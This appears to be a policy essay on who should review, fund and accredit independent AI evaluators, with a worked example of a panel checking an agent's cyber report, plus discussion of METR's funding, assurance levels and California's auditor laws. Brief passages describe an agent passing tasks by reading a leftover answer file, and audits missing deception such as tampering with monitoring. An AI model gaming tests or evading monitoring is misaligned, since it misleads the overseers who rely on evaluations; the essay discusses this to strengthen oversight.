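Outside evaluators must also have significant expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models, and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect any confidential business information they need to see. If a developer can't find a qualified evaluator after a reasonable search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, it may go ahead without one. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

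None of the suggested qualifications mentions statistics or measurement, yet the same chapter's examples of how to show internal validity include large enough samples, control of confounding variables, and agreement between the people who label results. A team of virologists could meet the qualifications and have no one trained to check these things. An economist with 20 years of measurement experience might not meet them unless the developer accepted that experience as relevant to the risk.

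These criteria apply to evaluators, not to the people who review their reports. The code mentions peer review only as one possible way to show that a result is reproducible. The code also may not settle what testing an agent requires, since the European Commission has called its regulatory thinking on agents preliminary.

In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes the expertise that different checks require instead of setting minimum qualifications. Rerunning tests requires technical knowledge of AI, knowledge of the risk being assessed, and the ability to handle statistical complications. Reviewing the method requires expertise in evaluation and in the risk, for example to judge whether a hacking contest tests real attacking ability or only skill at puzzles. Someone who reviews the whole argument for a model's safety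 should also have experience with structured safety arguments.

The Frontier Model Forum also notes that reviewing the method won't reveal a bug that appears only when the tests run, and that reviewing the argument relies on documents describing how a system should work, which may differ from how it does work. This account of what each check can miss is more useful than the EU's list for dividing up a review. The Forum is describing outsiders who check developers' own evaluations, but the same division would suit a panel checking an evaluator's report.

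The interests of the Frontier Model Forum's members probably influenced other parts of its guidance. The Forum lets developers choose when to bring in outside reviewers and how deeply they should look, and it recommends giving reviewers only the minimum information necessary. Developers have an obvious reason to prefer these terms. The Forum also says that people who combine deep knowledge of AI with expertise in fields such as biosecurity are rare and need dedicated training. This seems right, and it is another reason to divide the work among several people rather than wait for one who can do it all.

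### An example: three people review a cyber report

Suppose an evaluator gives Agent A one attempt at each of 60 cybersecurity tasks. The agent passes 27 of them, or 45%, and the evaluator concludes that it can break into small companies' networks without human help. The panel consists of an agent engineer, a penetration tester and a psychologist trained in statistics. Each first reads the report alone and writes down what the conclusion means and what evidence would count against it. They then divide the work as follows:

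| Reviewer | Reads or checks | Main questions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent engineer | The harness, all 27 successes and a random 15 of the 33 failures | Did the agent cheat? Did the set-up hold it back? |
| Penetration tester | All 60 tasks, the scorer and all 27 successes | Would these attacks work on a real network? |
| Psychologist | The choice of tasks, the human baseline, the data and the analysis | How uncertain is the score, and how far does it generalise? |

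All three also read the same ten transcripts, so each sees some of the evidence behind the others' judgements. If the evaluator's confidentiality rules allow it, the reviewers could have a model compare the report with the code and list contradictions for a person to verify.

The engineer and the penetration tester label the agent's successes independently. Both find that the agent passed four tasks by reading an answer file the evaluator had left in place. The penetration tester also objects to three other successes, in which the agent used a password printed in the task's instructions, because she thinks no real company would give an attacker its password. The engineer considers these three fair because the instructions didn't forbid using the password.

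Counting the four agreed cases as failures reduces the score to 23 out of 60, or 38%. Counting all seven as failures reduces it to 20 out of 60, or 33%. Three of the 15 failures the engineer read happened because the agent ran out of tokens, which suggests that about seven of all 33 did. If the agent would have passed all seven with a larger budget, the score would rise from 38% to 50%.

The psychologist notices that the 60 tasks run on only 12 practice networks, five tasks to each. An agent that understands one network will probably do well on all five of its tasks. If the correlation between results on the same network is 0.3, the 60 tasks provide about as much information as 60 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 27 independent ones. The 95% range around 38% is then roughly 20% to 57%, compared with 26% to 51% if every task were independent. The penetration tester adds that nobody was defending the networks,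 so the conclusion should cover only undefended practice networks.

The panel records every disagreement in a shared file. For the three password tasks, the entry lists each person's first label and reasons, the effect on the score, what evidence would settle the question, and whether anyone changed their mind after the discussion. The panel keeps the first labels so that readers can see when someone may have given way to a confident colleague.

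The published review should give both scores and explain who preferred which and why, rather than settle the matter by a vote. In a vote, the engineer and the psychologist could overrule the penetration tester on the passwords, although she knows the most about real attacks. Kirgis and colleagues handled their own disagreement in a similar way. They attributed the agents' failures partly to a lack of creativity, but reported that some co-authors blamed faulty reasoning or a tendency to get locked into an early idea. The password dispute is easier to resolve, because the evaluator can rerun the three tasks without the passwords.

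## Who should appoint, pay and oversee the reviewers

Someone has to choose the panel's members, pay them and get them access to the evaluator's files. Whoever does this can influence the result without asking anyone to lie. Suppose five qualified people would find one, three, four, six and nine errors in the same report. A commissioner who knows how strict each of them is can hire the one who will find a single error, and the review will be honest but misleading. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial auditing in which similar incentives systematically biased findings in management's favour.

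### Five possible commissioners

An evaluator that commissions a review of its own work will be tempted to pick a sympathetic reviewer or to submit its best report. The evaluator can offer the best access to tasks, code and scoring decisions, but it needs permission to share a developer's secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. An outside reviewer of work on an unreleased model would need access to the strictest level, where researchers refer to the model only by a codename. The best argument for letting the evaluator commission the review is that it can bring reviewers in before testing starts, when a faulty task is still easy to fix. The evaluator would be more credible if it announced the review at the start and gave up any right to block publication.

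Developers already commission outside assessments of their own claims. The Frontier Model Forum argues that these can build confidence, add methodological independence and supply missing expertise. But when a developer commissions reviews of other organisations' reports, it can choose which reports are checked. Suppose an evaluator publishes five reports that are favourable to a developer and five that are unfavourable, and each contains one mistake. If the developer pays for reviews of only the unfavourable reports, the public will hear only about the mistakes in those five and may conclude that the evaluator is biased against the company.

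Only the developer can give a reviewer access to its training records and unreleased models. But the evaluator has good reason not to show its private tasks to anyone the developer employs, since the tasks could end up in training data. The developer's main advantage is that it knows its own model well. OpenAI's staff, for example, noticed that a harness was discarding the model's reasoning. A developer can contribute this knowledge by commenting publicly on a draft, without appointing the reviewers.

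A rival evaluator has engineers who know how agents fail and can rerun tasks on their own machines. But it competes with the evaluator under review for staff, grants and developers' cooperation, so it may exaggerate faults. It may also overlook them if it expects that evaluator to review its own work next year. The evaluator under review may not want to show a competitor its private tasks. Still, evaluators can work together. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. A rival may therefore be a good place to find an agent engineer for the panel, but it should not choose the whole panel.

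A public body can protect secrets and draw on classified knowledge of real attacks, and legislators could give it the power to demand records. It doesn't need developers' money, but ministers may want to attract AI companies or avoid embarrassing them. The public body may also have ties to the evaluator. METR lists the AI Security Institute among its funders and partners, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. If either body commissioned a review of METR, it would be checking an organisation it had chosen to pay. A national audit office or statistics agency would probably avoid that conflict, but it would have to hire people who understand agents.

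A funder has a similar conflict, because a damning review makes its money look badly spent. It also can't order a developer to open its files. But it can set conditions before it pays a grant and hire reviewers without the developer's approval. Of the five, the funder is probably the best placed to start commissioning reviews now for an evaluator that depends on donations. Public bodies would be a better choice for evidence too sensitive for private reviewers.

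### What METR's funders know

METR's *Featured Research* page states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens. Donations provide most of METR's funding. It received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 it reported raising commitments of around $71 million in six months. These are pledges that may cover several years, so the total shouldn't be read as METR's annual budget.

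Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest but not every one. METR describes the free tokens it gets from developers as "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. With enough donations, it could pay for tokens to run public models, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records if the company refuses. Developers' control over access probably gives them more influence over METR than the tokens do. A funder could ask METR to publish each year the market value of the tokens it gets from each developer and any access a developer has withdrawn.

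METR's rules on donations seem to have become stricter. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an undated post in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, except senior decision-makers, and capped such donations at less than half its funding. METR now refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. It also promises to disclose in each company assessment any conflict of interest it couldn't remove, which gives a reviewer something specific to check.

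Donors get regular news of METR's work from METR itself. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes METR's Frontier Risk Report as more rigorous than any earlier independent study of catastrophic AI risk. That may be true, but the progress report includes no outside reviewer's opinion. It also lists the research note on how modelling assumptions affect time horizons, without mentioning that in March METR had corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. METR had published the correction elsewhere, and few charities would put such a technical point in a newsletter, but a donor who relied on the newsletter alone would not have known to ask about it.

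### What a funder without technical staff can do

A funder can require an evaluator to show its transcripts to experts even if the funder can't interpret them itself. The grant agreement could give the evaluator 30 days after publishing a report to open its files to reviewers of the funder's choice. The reviewers would get the table of results, the analysis code, every transcript the evaluator is free to share and supervised access to the private tasks. The funder should not hold copies, since each extra copy makes a leak more likely. If a developer's contract prevents the evaluator from sharing something, the evaluator should disclose the restriction in its report. The funder has to set the access requirement before the evaluator signs that contract, because the evaluator can't later share what it has promised to keep secret.

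A good time for the review is before the grant comes up for renewal, when the evaluator has a strong reason to answer questions. With a three-year grant, the funder could appoint a panel after two years and leave time for a written reply and corrections. It could choose the report that governments have relied on most and pick another at random, so the evaluator can't polish just one report for the review.

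Renewal of an evaluator's funding should not depend on a review finding no errors. METR has found and published several of its own errors, and an evaluator that expected to lose its funding over such errors would have good reason not to disclose them. It would be better to base renewal on whether the evaluator corrected its mistakes promptly and told the people who had relied on the wrong figures.

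The cost seems manageable. Three reviewers working 100 hours each at $150 an hour would cost $45,000. This is a rough guess that excludes the cost of rerunning agents, but the hourly rate is higher than the $120 that Hua and Lian paid their industry experts. One per cent of METR's $71 million in new commitments, or $710,000, would pay for 15 such reviews.

The funder should publish the reviewers' names, fees and instructions when the work begins, and the full review when it ends. It should agree the fees in advance so that they can't depend on the findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings. Some good reviewers may not want to sign criticism of an organisation they might later want to work for. A junior member could perhaps stay anonymous if the panel's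 leader signs, but if nobody signs, readers can't check for conflicts of interest.

Conflicts of interest from shared funding are easy to miss. METR's donors include pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, and it has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A reviewer at another AI safety nonprofit might depend on one of the same sources and hesitate to criticise a fellow grantee. The review's funder can check for this without technical knowledge by asking each candidate where their income and their employer's income came from over the past three years, then comparing the answers with the evaluator's list of donors.

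Some overlap may be acceptable. According to Brundage and colleagues, rules in other fields typically treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. A funder could start from a similar threshold. Economists, medical statisticians and specialists in educational testing are less likely to depend on AI safety grants, but agent engineers with no ties to the field may be harder to find. If the best available engineer has a conflict of interest, the funder can disclose it and have someone else recheck a sample of the engineer's work.

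Reviewers can also depend on the funder that hires them. A reviewer who wants another contract might exaggerate small faults to seem useful, or play down large ones in a project the funder likes. Hiring each reviewer only once would reduce both temptations, but the funder would have to find new people for each review.

The funder still has to understand the review, so it could ask the panel for a one-page table of the errors that matter, written so that a programme officer can use it without knowing the statistics. The table would show how each error changes the main result and whether the evaluator agrees, with a note of anything the panel couldn't check. For METR's regularisation mistake, one row would record that correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but barely changed the trend, and that METR agreed.

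When an evaluator has many donors, each may wait for another to pay for a review. Suppose a review costs $45,000 and would give each of 20 donors reassurance worth $10,000. Together they would gain $200,000, but none would gain enough to commission it alone. A lead funder could organise the review and split the bill. On a larger scale, Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of the quality of audits and auditors.

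### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to pay the evaluators themselves. Each leading AI company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. That spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion per company in mid-2025, so each contribution would have been about $10 million to $50 million. Philanthropists could add more.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, so that no company could hire a lenient one. Evaluators would need good internal security and a track record in testing AI systems, and would have to use approved methods, which the fund could update. An evaluator could assess the same company only for a set period. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected way for evaluators to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

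The fund could also pay for reviews of evaluators' reports, although the proposal for the fund doesn't include this. If five companies contributed at these rates, they would raise between $50 million and $250 million a year. Two percent of that would be $1 million to $5 million, enough for at least 20 reviews at $45,000 each. A separate committee should choose the reviewers, because the staff who picked an evaluator would not want to learn that they had picked badly.

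Pooling makes each evaluator less dependent on any one company, but the money would still come mainly from the companies as a group. Although they compete, they might all prefer evaluators who cause few delays. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. They don't propose a legal duty to contribute, so a company that disliked the results could stop paying. Commitments lasting several years would reduce that risk. METR might also have to decide whether money from the pool counts as funding from AI companies, which it does not accept.

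### Who would check the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want evaluation to develop into auditing, in which outside experts see confidential material and publish conclusions that other people can rely on. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit can provide:

| Level | Main evidence | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company's own statements, plus tests lasting a few weeks | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
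| AAL-2 | Direct evidence gathered over months | Problems in areas nobody sampled, and undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Access to all models and relevant records over several years | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous monitoring, including checks on hardware | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

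They think that all frontier AI should meet at least AAL-1, and that the leading companies should soon aim for AAL-2. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They call the cost estimates highly uncertain.

Reviews of evaluators' reports could use similar labels. A statistician who recalculates a result from public data provides much less assurance than a panel that reads the transcripts and reruns the private tasks, but a newspaper might say that both had "verified" the report.

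Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The United States created the PCAOB after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to oversee the firms that audit public companies. The AI version would set standards, inspect the quality of audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. The government would have final approval of its standards. Auditors would have to document their methods and reasoning well enough for another auditor to verify the results.

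As described, AAL-3 gives an oversight body unredacted reports and lets it inspect the audit itself. These inspections could begin before AAL-3's more difficult technology is available. An oversight body with permission to see the files could start with a random sample of today's reports, for example by rereading 50 transcripts from each and recalculating the main result.

The paper has several authors who work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, including METR's president. Their organisations could benefit from greater demand for audits. But the paper also proposes a body that could inspect those organisations' work and withdraw their accreditation, so the proposal isn't purely self-interested. The paper notes that most of its listed authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

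The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, deals mainly with the relationship between evaluator and developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, it requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and opposes payment that depends on the results. It also supports evaluators' freedom to choose methods and measures of success, and the Forum recommends it as a baseline for contracts. These rules make it harder for a developer to influence a report, but an independent evaluator can still fit a curve badly, so a funder could require evaluators to follow AEF-1 and also pay for a review of their reports.

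### Accreditation and its risks

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* presents practitioners' arguments for accreditation. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, would set up accreditation first, because clients can't tell which firms are competent. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, argues that an auditor paid by its client will always seem biased unless an accreditor checks that everyone follows the same rules. Fathom also wants a code of conduct, standards of practice, and clear rules on who is liable when an AI system passes an evaluation and later causes harm.

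Both men work for firms that could win business from an accreditation system. Fathom also has an interest, since the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names it as the source of the state's bill on AI auditors. But the problem they describe is real, because a foundation choosing between two evaluators would have as much trouble judging their competence as Brown's clients do.

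Critics can object that it is too early to accredit anyone, because nobody knows which methods will last. Brown himself calls agents the hardest systems to test and says repeatable tests of them are very difficult. Suppose an accreditor had required evaluators of coding agents to use SWE-bench Verified in 2024. This would have seemed sensible until OpenAI's later audit found many faulty tasks. Accredited evaluators might have had to keep using the benchmark until a committee changed the rule.

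Accreditation can also favour established organisations. Fees and paperwork costing $100,000 would take 10% of the budget of a group that spends $1 million a year, but only 0.5% for one that spends $20 million. Independence rules borrowed from accounting could also be hard to meet. An evaluator that earned all its income equally from five developers would get 20% from each, more than the usual limits on income from a single client allow. Brundage and colleagues accept that a higher limit may be necessary because there are few frontier developers.

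Supporters reply that an accreditor can test competence and conduct without prescribing methods. Fathom wants standards to set minimum goals for an evaluation and leave the choice of tests open. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their methods, offer different tiers of certification with endorsements for specialties, and maintain a large and varied pool of auditors. An accreditor could go further and test the skill that matters by giving applicants an old report with known errors and counting how many they find. It could update the test every year.

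This reply deals fairly well with the worry about immature methods. It deals less well with the worry about incumbents, because established evaluators would probably supply many of the experts who design the tests. Lower fees for small groups and committee seats for outsiders would help. Anyone should also remain free to check public data and publish criticism without accreditation. ErnestScribbler's useful check of METR's statistics was a pseudonymous blog post, and few accreditors would have approved its author. Accreditation makes more sense for people who inspect confidential files on the public's behalf.

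### US laws and the White House accord

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop rules for "independent verification organizations" (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). These are auditors that the state recognises as having expertise in assessing AI risks.

SB 813 addresses competence only in general terms. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks, can identify suitable metrics and methods, and has staff with "sufficient technical expertise". The agency could interpret this to include statistics and experience with agents, but the law mentions neither. Auditors may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

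The law also requires the agency to develop procedures for suspending auditors or ending their designation. These must take account of false statements in audit reports, poor documentation, conflicts of interest and conduct that casts doubt on an auditor's competence. Each designated auditor must report annually on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. But the law doesn't require anyone to inspect a sample of audits, so the agency might learn of a bad one only if someone complains.

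California's SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire the auditors it covers. It defines an AI audit as a check of the controls that a system needs to comply with state law, so it may not apply to someone reviewing an independent report on what an agent can do. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the June version of the bill, which would have created a state commission on AI safety standards. Legislators dropped the commission before passing the bill.

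The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. CIO Dive describes standards for independence, transparency and integrity, which concern auditors' conduct more than their technical skill. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) analysed a version that let the public report misconduct by auditors, and estimated that it would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. Legislators had more than a year to amend the bill after that analysis, so the final provisions and cost may differ. The philanthropic funder Omidyar Network (2026) supported both bills. Supporting legislation is another way for a funder without technical staff to improve oversight.

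Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028. Setting a start date creates demand for auditors but doesn't determine who is competent to do the work or who will check it. California's criteria are due by January 1, 2028, so Illinois companies could use them to choose an auditor, even if Illinois doesn't require it.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. A company that signed it could legally replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, and no official could use the accord to bar an auditor for incompetence.
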